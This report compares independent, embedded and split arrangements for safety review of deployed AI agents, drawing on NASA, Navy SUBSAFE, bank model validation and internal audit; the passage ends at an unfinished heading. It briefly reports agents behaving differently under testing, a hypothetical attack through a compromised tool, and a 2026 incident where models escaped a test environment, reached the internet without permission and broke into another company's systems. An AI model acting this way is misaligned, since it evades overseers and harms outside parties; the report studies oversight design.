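# Where AI safety review should sit within an organization deploying agents

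## What safety review of an AI agent decides, and where it can sit

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code, sending messages or moving money, over many steps and with limited human direction. An organization uses safety review to decide whether it may deploy an agent, or change one already in use, and on what conditions. Deployment means any real use, whether by the public, by customers or by the organization's own staff, so an agent that only handles a company's internal expense claims still counts as deployed. Organizations deploying agents now have to decide whether the people who carry out the review should report to the same manager who owns the product and its launch date.

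There is no consensus on what defines an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organizations deploying agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, counts a system as an agent if it works with little oversight, pursues a broad goal by breaking it into parts, changes its surroundings through tools, and handles vague instructions. In practice, the survey required at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step direction, and the ability to write to a computer as well as read from it. A chatbot that only answers questions doesn't meet these criteria. Its bad answers usually do harm when a person acts on them, while an agent has already taken a bad step by the time anyone reads about it.

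### What a review has to settle

Permissions are the natural place to start, because they limit the damage an agent can do. IMDA advises giving an agent only the tools and data its task needs. For example, a coding assistant with a good copy of the software documentation may not need web search. The risk also depends on whether the agent can alter a database or only read it, and whether anyone can undo its actions. An email to an outside party is harder to undo than a meeting booked at the wrong time.

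Permissions also become outdated. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical example. A company lets an agent handle procurement, gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts to save trouble, and checks that access only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action in them. The attack requires no exotic technology, and a careful review at launch would not have been enough to prevent it.

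The review also decides which tests the agent must pass. IMDA suggests checking whether the agent completes the whole task, follows policy and uses its tools correctly. It is less clear how much a pass proves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently when they are being tested, and that current evaluation methods can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. Both guides therefore recommend a gradual rollout, which moves much of the reviewer's work to after launch.

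That makes monitoring part of the approval. The reviewer has to decide what the system logs, who reads the logs and what triggers an alert. IMDA's examples of triggers are attempts at unauthorized access and repeated failures to call a tool. Agents can work faster than people can watch them, and their logs can be enormous and repetitive, so an approval "subject to monitoring" means little unless it names the person responsible for it.

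Someone must also be able to switch the agent off. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they examined. Four had no documented way to do so, although they run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. An employee will hesitate to stop forty useful agents because one is misbehaving. The review should specify who may use the off switch and when.

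Some risk will remain after all this, and a person has to accept it. IMDA leaves this to "organisations" rather than to a particular person. NASA's governance directive (2023) requires specialists outside the project to concur that a safety risk is acceptable. If human safety is at stake, the people who will actually bear the risk must also agree to bear it. The program or project manager then formally accepts it. When an agent moves customers' money, those customers bear risk too, but it is not obvious who could agree to it on their behalf.

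### What a developer can inspect and a buyer cannot

Two kinds of organization face these decisions. A developer trains a model and deploys agents that run on it. A buyer, such as a bank or a hospital, deploys an agent it got from someone else.

The developer's reviewers can in principle see almost everything about the model, but they cannot see every office and hospital ward where customers will use the agent. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists model evaluations, logs, codebases and infrastructure among the things a company's own auditors could access. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes a typical review sequence for severe risks. Internal teams first measure whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, then test whether the safeguards work. The company then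 judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment.

The buyer has the opposite problem. Its reviewers know the workflow, the data and the staff. They can set the agent's permissions and read whatever logs the vendor exposes. But, as Staufer and colleagues put it in their study of one business platform, "the deployer cannot inspect underlying model behavior". It has to go by what the vendor will tell it, and at the end of 2025 that was not much. Of the 30 agents in the index, 25 came with no published internal safety results and 23 with no information about outside testing. Only four had a published safety document about the agent itself, as opposed to the model underneath. (The index counts public information; a large customer with a good lawyer may get more.)

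IMDA advises buyers to write security and performance terms into the contract, and to look for products with narrow access keys, a separate identity for each agent and a record of every tool call. If a product lacks these controls, the buyer should build its own or limit the agent to a smaller task. IMDA added practices on third-party agents to its guidance in May 2026, as the law firm Baker McKenzie reported in *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

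Many companies are both buyers and suppliers. Nearly all the agents in the index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so a firm that builds an agent on one of them is a buyer of the model and a supplier to its own customers.

Where review should sit depends partly on whether the organization developed the model or bought it. A reviewer who joins a developer's product team gains access to people who know how the model came to behave as it does. At a buyer such as a hospital, joining the team still teaches the reviewer a great deal about the workflow, but nobody on the team has that knowledge of the model, and reorganizing the hospital won't let its staff examine the vendor's model.

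### Five questions inside the word "independent"

People often speak of an independent reviewer as if independence were a single property. It is at least five, and they come apart:

- Who appoints the reviewer, and who can remove them?
- Who pays?
- Who assesses the reviewer's work?
- Who can stop a deployment?
- Who hears an appeal when the reviewer and the product's owner disagree?

NASA's arrangement is the best-documented case of an organization giving different answers to different questions. It rests on technical authority, the recognized right to set technical safety requirements, grant exceptions to them and refuse approval. It has three branches: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, which date from around 2007, explain how the engineering branch worked for an individual project. The engineer with technical authority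 was independent of the project in appointment, pay and assessment. The head of the agency formally delegated the authority through a chain that excluded the project, the funding came from outside the project, and the engineering management of the NASA center signed the engineer's performance appraisal.

On stopping things, much less so. If that engineer formally dissented from a project decision, the project could in general go ahead anyway. The manager proceeded "at risk" while the next level up, on both sides, heard about it and worked on the disagreement. An unresolved appeal climbed the two chains of command together, level by level, to the Administrator if necessary. (The people on that ladder have since changed: in its 2026 realignment NASA made its associate administrator chief engineer as well.)

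On some NASA projects, the engineer with technical authority also served as the project's systems engineering manager. In those cases, as an exception to the usual appointment rule, the project manager had to agree to the appointment. Because such a person could end up reviewing their own work, NASA required a second engineer, without the double role, to agree to any change in the requirements set at that level.

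Internal audit, the department that checks a company's controls on behalf of its board, shows a similar split. According to BDO's summary, *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024*, the profession's 2024 standards have the board approve the appointment of the head of audit and contribute to that person's performance assessment, while the board's audit committee approves the budget. This makes the head of audit about as independent of product management as an employee can be. But auditors produce assurance, which Gomez and colleagues define as evidence-backed statements that controls are effective. Such a statement does not itself halt a launch, though it may lead the board to do so.

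Conversely, a product manager can give a reviewer on the team the power to halt a release while still hiring, paying and appraising that reviewer. Once the reviewer has used that power against the manager's wishes, whether they can keep using it depends on the manager's character.

This report compares three arrangements. In the independent model, reviewers have their own management, budget and reporting line, separate from those of the people who own the product and its schedule. In the embedded model, reviewers belong to the team that builds or runs the agent and answer to that team's management. In the split model, reviewers work with the team every day, but someone outside it appoints, pays and assesses them.

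| | Independent | Embedded | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the reviewer works | Outside the team | In the team | In the team |
| Who appoints and removes | Reviewers' own management | Product management | Someone outside the team |
| Who pays | Separate budget | Product budget | Budget outside the team |
| Who assesses | Reviewers' own management | Product management | Someone outside the team |
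| Who can stop a deployment | The reviewer, if the rules grant it | Product management, unless it delegates | The reviewer, if the rules grant it |
| Who hears an appeal | Usually an executive above both lines | Usually product management's own superior | Usually an executive above both lines |

The independent and split models in the table distribute power in much the same way, but differ in where the reviewer works day to day. None of the three models settles who has the right to stop a deployment, so an organization can announce an independent safety office without ever putting that right in writing.

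In practice, organizations mix the models. In IMDA's illustration of how a company might divide the work on agents, product teams test before launch and monitor afterward, a cybersecurity team sets baseline guardrails and attacks the system to find weaknesses, and senior leaders decide which uses to permit. A company that copied this would have embedded review for most purposes and a separate check only on security.

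### Advice, signature and veto

"The safety team signs off on every release" can describe three different powers. The reviewer may only give advice, which leaves the decision to the product's owner. If the organization requires the reviewer's signature, the reviewer can block a launch by doing nothing, because it can't go ahead without the signature. If the reviewer has a veto, the deployment goes ahead unless the reviewer halts it. A veto is the authority to stop a deployment until a named, more senior person overrules the reviewer.

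A single NASA engineer could hold more than one of these powers in the same meeting. On a project's review board, the engineer with technical authority mostly spoke as an experienced colleague, and the chair did not have to follow the advice. But if the project wanted a waiver (formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement) and the requirement belonged to the technical authorities, their answer was binding. The project could accept it, appeal or withdraw the request. The 2023 directive requires concurrence before anyone accepts a safety risk, which makes that concurrence a required signature.

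For agents, a signature and a veto differ most after launch. In the procurement scenario, a reviewer could have signed in good faith on the first day and had no further involvement while other agents came to depend on this one. A reviewer with a veto could still have used it months later, but only if they were still watching. An organization could require a new signature for each change to an agent's model, tools or permissions. That would make signatures somewhat closer to a veto, but it would require many of them and would still have missed the other agents' growing reliance, which nobody had to approve.

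### Closeness and distance

A reviewer has to know enough to find a problem and be free enough to act on it. Reviewers who work further from the team have more freedom to act, but they tend to know less about what they are reviewing.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems, while outside assessors bring independent methods and fresh perspectives, and so can complement internal review without replacing it. The Forum's members are developers with an interest in keeping review in-house, but Gomez and colleagues, who have no such interest, reach much the same conclusion. They find that auditors with access to technical information give better assurance, and that in-house auditors are safer to trust with secrets but raise more doubts about independence than an outside firm does.

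Reviewers who work close to a project can lose their independence through capture or schedule pressure. Capture means that reviewers come to share the interests of the people they review, which can happen without bad faith, through ordinary daily contact. Schedule pressure is the push to approve because of a deadline, a competitor or a budget. A reviewer at a distance is less exposed to both, but may learn of a design decision only after it has become hard to reverse. NASA took its technical authorities off the projects' payrolls but, apparently to avoid this problem, gave them seats on the projects' boards for the "access and knowledge of issues and their context" that the seats would bring.

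How close a reviewer needs to be depends on what is under review. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the model itself, of the systems around it and of the company's decision-making. Findings about a model go out of date quickly because attackers invent new ways around its safeguards, and producing them takes scarce specialists. Findings about who may overrule whom last much longer, and an ordinary auditor can check them. So a distant reviewer may do well at reviewing escalation rules but badly at checking whether the latest version of an agent still refuses the requests that the previous version refused.

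### Why compare with NASA and hospitals

AI companies have had only a few years to try different places for safety review. NASA and hospitals have debated where to put safety reviewers for decades, and both have left records. NASA adopted its system on the recommendation of the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and has revised it since. Researchers have studied hospital safety officers at work. Hospitals also resemble organizations that buy agents, because they depend on equipment and software that other companies make. In both settings, competent people with a legitimate goal, such as a launch or a full ward, work beside someone whose job is sometimes to slow them down.

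The comparison has limits, including the pace of change. The NASA FAQs illustrate a waiver with a pressure tank that must meet a required safety factor. A project may decide to change the tank's material if it tells the next level up, but it must ask the technical authority before going below the safety factor. Everyone knows what that number means, and the tank stays the same from month to month. An agent has no such number, and the same instruction can produce different actions on different runs. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major new models were arriving about every 110 days, so the version a reviewer approved may not be in service for long.

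The other limit is that reviewers of agents have far less experience to draw on. NASA's engineering requirements rely heavily on data from past tests and flights, and a technical authority who refuses a waiver can cite that data. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of their 30 agents, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that technical standards for testing the most capable models do not yet exist. A technical authority for agents would therefore have to write many of its requirements while enforcing them, and a product manager who called a particular requirement arbitrary would sometimes be right. The NASA and hospital examples are more useful for understanding how reviewers and managers deal with each other than for judging how much a reviewer of agents needs to know.

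## The case for a safety authority outside the product line

The usual argument for an independent safety authority has three steps:

1. Managers who own a schedule discount risks that would delay it.
2. A reviewer whose pay and career depend on those managers will come to discount the same risks.
3. So the power to refuse must lie with someone whose pay and career do not depend on them.

Suppose a company plans to launch an agent on Monday that issues refunds to customers. On Friday a tester finds that it sometimes refunds the wrong account. The product manager has promised the date, can think of several reasons why the test was unrealistic, and decides the tester's bonus. If the argument for an outside safety authority is right, the agent will go live on Monday even if everyone involved is honest.

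### Do managers with a deadline discount risk?

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the northeastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. It had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last maintenance period, the shipyard inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on the understanding that the inspections would not delay the ship. Sullivan told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) that 14 percent of those joints were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole ship. Although the test was finding problems, the ship went to sea with some 2,850 joints that nobody had tested this way. Nobody knows exactly why Thresher sank, but the Navy believes at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room.

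The admiral who led the court of inquiry into the loss of the submarine Thresher told Congress that workers had treated design criteria outside the nuclear plant as goals rather than requirements. According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, they departed from those criteria to finish on time.

Bank regulators have described a milder form of the same bias. In their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency warned that business units are less likely to challenge a model's output when it works to their advantage. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, makes a similar point about AI developers. Researchers and engineers who want to release a model may play down worrying test results, consciously or not. A pause would cost the company so much that its staff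 have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Schuett infers this from incentives and doesn't measure the effect.

But managers also suffer when a product fails. Schuett himself notes that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. So the argument's first step is most convincing when the harm would come late, fall on someone else or be hard to trace to the decision. A manager will hear about a wrong refund within days because the customer will be angry. But an agent whose access slowly becomes too broad, as in the earlier procurement scenario, may cause no trouble until the manager has changed jobs.

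### Does the reviewer follow the paymaster?

There is less evidence for the second step. The Federal Reserve and OCC assumed it when they advised banks that reviewers have better incentives if the bank separates them from development and pays them for the quality of their reviews. That was the judgment of experienced supervisors, but they cited no measurements.

A fraud at a Navy supplier fits the pattern. The Justice Department alleged that a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, spent 30 years supplying submarine castings that had failed laboratory tests. The foundry's director of metallurgy, who was testing her own employer's steel, falsified results for more than 240 productions of steel, according to the Department of Energy (2022), and a court sentenced her to 30 months in prison. Still, one person's fraud is weak evidence of how an ordinary reviewer behaves under ordinary pressure.

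Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion plants, is hard to reconcile with the second step. NASA (2003), which studied it for lessons about human spaceflight, found that it held total responsibility for both the program and its safety and had built safety into its own organization. Critical decisions needed the agreement of every relevant technical manager as well as the program manager. If the second step were right, those technical managers should have become lenient. Yet workers built the nuclear plant of the submarine Thresher to exacting tolerances and did not do the same for the rest of the vessel, although the written specifications were fairly similar.

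One explanation is that Naval Reactors did not answer to the shipyard, so to the yard it was an outside authority. It also had advantages that most AI companies lack. NASA described a very stable program with long-term relationships with three main contractors, conservative requirements, and a short path from any engineer to the director. If the person at the top of the reviewer's reporting chain cares more about safety than about the schedule, it may not matter much that the program is in the same chain. But this arrangement depends on that person staying.

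### Does the power to refuse have to lie elsewhere?

The first two steps, if true, are good reasons to give someone other than the product manager control over a reviewer's appointment, pay and appraisal. They don't show that the reviewer has to work outside the product line, or that the reviewer must be able to refuse a launch rather than report to someone who can.

Outside reviewers are also biased. Delays don't hurt them, but they may be blamed for an accident, so they have a reason to refuse too often. Giving them an unlimited veto would replace one biased judgment with another. The Navy, banks and corporate boards have each dealt with this differently. Navy safety staff can stop a submarine's certification, bank reviewers can reject a model, and internal auditors can only report what they find.

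### SUBSAFE: three parties that must agree

The Navy created its Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE, within two months of losing Thresher. Its only purpose is to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the submarine can surface if water gets in. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

In his 2003 testimony, Sullivan described three organizationally independent parties inside the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships. The program manager controls cost and schedule and is accountable for meeting the safety requirements. The technical authority, a group of experts who each hold a formal warrant in a particular field, sets those requirements and decides whether to waive them. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office audits the organizations that do the work, including headquarters.

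When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the program manager collects the evidence on a formal checklist and presents it to a certifying official. Representatives of the technical authority and the safety office must attend, and both must concur. Any of the three parties can stop the process until someone resolves the issue. The official must also confirm that the group has discussed and resolved any dissent. After the trials, the Navy does a second review before it allows unrestricted operations.

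The Program Executive Officer for Submarines, who is on the program side, certifies new submarines. The independent parties can therefore withhold their agreement, but they can't approve a submarine themselves. After a major overhaul, the head of the directorate that contains the safety office certifies the submarine. The safety office is independent of the program manager but part of the same command.

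SUBSAFE also applies after approval. Anyone who works on a certified system has to record the work, sign for it and restore the system to its certified condition. The Navy can be this strict because it has drawn a boundary around the parts that keep the submarine watertight and able to surface, and the rule applies only inside it. A company could draw a similar boundary around an agent's power to move money, for example, and require a new signature for any change inside it while leaving the team free to change the rest of the agent.

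Submarine losses fell sharply after 1963. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by the time Sullivan testified, but it lost only USS Scorpion, in 1968, with 99 people aboard. The Navy had never lost a submarine with SUBSAFE certification, which Scorpion lacked.

That drop is too large to be luck, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the separation of powers. The Navy changed its design rules, its control of materials and its audits at about the same time, and the submarines of 1915 were much cruder than those of 1963. The safety office, one of the three parties, became an independent organization only in September 1985, when the Navy had already gone 22 years without losing a certified submarine.

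But the program was less healthy in those years than the loss record suggests. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success" and people again starting to treat standards as goals, almost exactly what the court of inquiry had found in 1963. The Navy concluded that safety organizations need enough authority and freedom from outside pressure. The loss record is therefore good evidence for the program as a whole, but the evidence for the independent safety office is mostly that the Navy decided it needed one after reviewing its own slipping standards.

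About six weeks before the loss of Columbia, NASA (2002) listed separate verification of compliance and sparing use of waivers among the program's key attributes. The loss led NASA to adopt its own technical authorities.

### Banks: effective challenge, with and without a separate structure

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to have each model validated, generally by people who had not developed it, did not use it and had no stake in the result. The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can bring about changes. The regulators said this depended on incentives, competence and influence. Without influence, even a validator who understands the model perfectly can do little, because the trading desk can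 ignore the report.

Validators were supposed to have explicit authority to challenge developers and take their findings higher up. If a model had severe deficiencies that its developers could not fix, the bank was to reject it. The regulators also suggested judging validators' influence by whether the bank had repeatedly changed its models, or how it used them, as a result of validation.

The guidance was less strict about structure than its reputation suggests. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that independence "is not an end in itself" and that supervisors should judge it by actions and outcomes. Developers could do some of the validation themselves if an independent person reviewed it critically and did additional checks.

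The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. It keeps effective challenge and still calls for reviewers independent enough to stay objective, but under the new guidance the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". It also accepts that a bank may use a model before validating it because of an urgent business need, with tighter limits or closer monitoring in the meantime. The 2011 text also allowed for missing validation, but the reasons it gave were a lack of data and similar limitations.

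The new guidance also has less force. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as law. The 2026 version isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The regulators expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They attributed the revision to supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modeling, none of which is a finding that independent validators had done badly.

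The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving." If a bank's agent consults a conventional credit-scoring model, the guidance covers the model but not what the agent does with the score. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that general expectations for risk management at banks still apply to agents. The regulators said they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. For now, a bank that wants independent validation of its agents has to extend the practice to them itself.

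### The three lines model and Schuett's proposal

Validators examine particular models. Someone also has to check whether the validators do their work well, and in most large companies internal audit does this.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model divides the work of managing risk among three groups. The first line is the business, which provides the product and is ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line consists of specialists, such as a risk or compliance department, who help the business but also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which stays out of daily operations and reports to the board of directors.

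The board needs a safety authority outside the product line because most of its members work part-time and know mainly what the executives tell them. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells it how far it can rely on the chief risk officer's assessment.

Based on public information, the leading AI developers did not seem to have an internal audit function or to have adopted the three lines model when Schuett wrote. He proposed that they create an internal audit function.

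The auditors' main job would be to find risk management that doesn't work. They could ask why the company tests for some dangerous abilities and not others, and whether laboratory results predict behavior in real use. They could sit in on discussions of test results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could check whether the company follows its safety framework, the published document in which it promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind its models. They would attend meetings and interview staff as well as read documents, because people can comply with a framework on paper without taking it seriously.

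The auditors would also report on the company's risks to the board without going through its executives. Finally, they would be a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer who thought a model was dangerous could tell someone outside the management chain without taking sensitive information out of the company.

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, less fraud and better financial performance. The findings are mostly correlations from ordinary companies, and a well-run company may be more likely to have a good audit department. When Schuett wrote, no one had tested whether internal audit brings these benefits at an AI developer.

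### How to build an audit function

Two years later, Gomez and colleagues worked through four practical questions that Schuett had left open: what to audit, who should audit it, how often, and what the auditors may see.

They recommend auditing more than the model. An audit of the surrounding systems would check whether the logs capture what they should and whether the response team can contain an incident. An audit of governance would check who made a deployment decision and on what information. Each kind of audit can miss problems the others would catch. Their example is the credit bureau Equifax, which might well have passed a governance audit before its 2017 breach because it had risk registers and incident policies, even though it had not patched vulnerabilities it knew about.

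A company can use its own staff for this work, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues favor a head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists and can keep the most sensitive material from those specialists. They also want a cooling-off period, so that engineers who move into audit don't inspect controls they recently designed. The mix can change over time, as it did at the British bank Monzo, which went from a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

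Frequency is the hardest of the four to settle for AI. Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year, but at the release pace mentioned earlier, a developer may bring out three major models between audits. Quarterly audits would be more current, but they would take up much of the time of the engineers who are supposed to be making the system safe. A quick special review takes six to eight weeks, about half the interval between releases. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest annual audits for slow-changing areas such as decision rights, extra reviews after an incident or an unexpected jump in ability, and automated checks for systems that produce a constant stream of data, though those checks need auditing too.

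Access determines how much an auditor can conclude. Organization charts and policies show what the company intends, and procedures show whether a control could work, but auditors need interviews, incident records and technical data about the model, such as logs and test results, to find out whether it does. The technical data is also the most dangerous to leak, so Gomez and colleagues suggest supervised rooms and time limits. OpenAI did something like this when it let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, read the internal reasoning of two of its models under limits on time and volume. If a company can't give that kind of access, its auditors should say they are offering only limited assurance.

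Even a good audit may come too late to stop a launch. In the refund example, an internal auditor might tell the board in March that the company had ignored test results in January. That would help with the next launch, but the problem would already have affected customers.

### Objections and replies

Reviewers outside a team will miss things that people inside it know. The Navy addresses this by making its technical authorities experts in the field they rule on, and the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted validators who were familiar with the business line. This works if an organization can staff two sets of experts. Even the Navy found that difficult. Sullivan reported hiring more than 1,000 engineers for a net gain of 300, and he was still worried about having enough people to oversee submarine work. Schuett doubts that many candidates know both AI and auditing. A company with only four people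 who understand its agents well would have to take some of them away from building to staff an independent office.

Separate review could also turn into paperwork. SUBSAFE depends heavily on records, and the Navy won't certify a submarine without them, however good the work was. But the Tacoma foundry's falsified results looked like any others, and its owner learned of the falsification only in 2017, according to the Associated Press (Johnson, 2020). The remedy is to check some of the work itself, as Navy auditors do when they inspect a sample of installed equipment and watch work in progress. By the test in the 2011 bank guidance, an office that has reviewed forty launches and changed none of them probably isn't doing much.

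Teams may also hide problems from a reviewer they regard as an outsider. Schuett concedes that executives and researchers may resist auditors who could find flaws in their work, particularly if they might be personally liable. His whistleblower channel helps only when somebody is willing to use it. But reviewers with their own access to an agent and its logs can rerun a test themselves instead of relying on the team's report, whereas a steel casting is hard to retest once a shipyard has welded it into a hull. The agent may still behave differently when someone is testing it.

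The strongest objection to the independent model is that senior managers can capture the reviewer. If the chief executive has promised the Monday launch, a safety office that reports to the chief executive has the same problem the tester had, only higher up. This is why internal audit reports to the board. Schuett admits that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors anyway, and he wants outside auditors and testers as a further check. The board may not be able to withstand the pressure either. In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them. After an outcry inside and outside the company, directors had to resign. Schuett uses the episode to show how much a board needs its own information, but adds that nobody can tell what an audit function would have changed. The episode also suggests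 that good information is not enough when the staff side with the chief executive.

Finally, builders may stop feeling responsible for safety once another office has the job. On paper, none of these systems lets them. The Navy's program manager personally attests that the submarine is fit for sea, and the three lines model leaves the ultimate responsibility with the business. But people can sign a form without feeling much, and the complacency of the 1980s grew up in a program full of signatures. (It can't have been a reaction to the independent safety office, which the Navy set up in the middle of those reviews.)

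Besides requiring signatures, the Navy plays a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing in its annual training, and many designers and senior managers go along on the sea trials of the submarines they worked on. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be to run a new agent on the product team's own email and expenses before running it on a customer's.

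## The case for reviewers inside the product team

Product teams determine much of an agent's safety long before anyone asks for approval. Suppose a team planning a refund agent has to decide whether it may send money to any account a customer names, or only back to the card that paid for the order. The card-only design makes it very hard to refund a stranger, and a reviewer in the planning meeting can argue for it in an hour's discussion. If the reviewer first sees the agent on the Friday before launch, they can still recommend that design, but the payment code, tests and help pages will already assume that refunds can go to any account, so in practice the reviewer can only accept the agent or delay it.

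The embedded model puts a reviewer in that first meeting, and the case for this gets stronger as release schedules shorten. According to Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson suggested that this wasn't a fair description. Teams may be able to run a set of tests in a few days, but they can rarely redesign whatever fails in that time.

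Builders also know things about an agent that they don't think to put in a launch document and that an outside reviewer wouldn't know to ask about. They may know that all their test customers had only one card, that someone swapped the underlying model on Tuesday, or that the agent tends to skip its confirmation step when the queue is long.

Formal tests can miss problems that people notice in daily work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model trained for long tasks. Their use of it revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored access for a limited group.

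However, it isn't enough for a local team to know about a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had already seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. A supporter of embedding could say that a safety reviewer should have been sitting with that team, but a skeptic could reply that the team did notice the problem and lacked a rule about whom to tell.

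The third argument is that people tend to take a suggestion from a colleague who shares their work but argue with the same suggestion from an inspector. A hospital pharmacist who joins the ward round, for example, can propose a different dose before the doctor has written the order. But if the team nearly always takes an embedded reviewer's advice, the reviewer may have learned to hold back advice the team would reject.

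Embedding reviewers also means a small company doesn't have to staff a separate office. A reviewer who is there every day can see an agent's permissions grow, a change nobody noticed in the procurement scenario.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, explains why knowledge matters so much. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide and the only kind an organization chart shows, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions.

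In their basic model, a boss and a subordinate have several possible projects in front of them and can also do nothing. At first, neither can tell the projects apart, and at least one is so bad that nobody would pick at random. Each can make an effort to learn the facts. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. After that:

- If the boss has learned the facts, the boss picks the project that the boss likes best.
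- If only the subordinate has learned them, the subordinate recommends a project. The boss approves it if their interests are close enough for the recommendation to beat doing nothing.
- If neither has learned them, nothing happens.

So the subordinate decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, even though the boss has all the formal authority, and a boss who rarely knows the facts mostly approves other people's choices.

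In the model, checking by the boss also reduces the subordinate's effort. An informed boss ignores the recommendation, so learning the facts helps the subordinate get their way only when the boss hasn't learned them. Suppose that getting their way is worth 1 to the subordinate and that effort *e* costs *e*²/2. The subordinate then chooses *e* to maximize (1 − *E*)*e* − *e*²/2, which gives *e* = 1 − *E*, so any increase in the boss's checking, *E*, reduces the subordinate's effort by the same amount.

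This can leave the organization knowing less. If the boss learns the facts 20 percent of the time, the subordinate learns them 80 percent of the time, and at least one of them is informed in 84 percent of cases. If the boss triples that figure to 60 percent, the subordinate drops to 40 percent, and the share of cases in which anyone is informed falls to 76 percent. A boss who knew the facts 90 percent of the time would do better than either, at 91 percent, but few bosses know that much about their subordinates' work. (The exact figures depend on the assumed cost of effort. The general point is that a boss who often overrules gives the subordinate less reason to find things out.)

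The boss can restore the subordinate's motivation by handing over the right to decide, but the subordinate's choice then stands even when the boss knows of something better. Aghion and Tirole find that delegating is more likely to be worthwhile when the two want similar things or when the decision matters little to the boss. They also show that overloading a boss with work can be useful, because the subordinate can then count on the boss having no time to interfere.

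### A veto without information

A safety reviewer who has a veto but knows little about the agent can't tell a dangerous launch from a safe one, so they can only approve whatever the team recommends or refuse everything. A company would soon take the veto away from someone who refused everything. Most reviewers in this position would therefore approve, and the team would in effect be making the decision.

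If the model is right, overruling the team on weak grounds also discourages engineers from investigating problems. For example, if a reviewer responds to every refund agent by capping refunds at $20, an engineer who expects the cap has less reason to spend a week finding out why the agent picks the wrong account. The cap then limits the damage without anyone learning what caused it.

But a veto can also make a team learn more, because a reviewer can refuse to approve a launch until the team supplies evidence. The Navy does roughly this when it makes a submarine's program manager collect the proof for certification. The basic model leaves this out because the boss in it can't make approval depend on how thoroughly the subordinate investigated. The reviewer must still know enough to recognize weak evidence, but that takes less knowledge than finding the problem alone.

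The bigger difficulty in applying the model to safety is that it works best when both sides want roughly the same thing. A team that discovers a problem three days before launch has information that the reviewer lacks and a reason not to share it. The model therefore supports putting a reviewer inside the team, but it gives no reason to let the product manager set that reviewer's pay. The manager can also ignore the reviewer's advice, however well informed the reviewer is.

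### OpenAI puts safety under research

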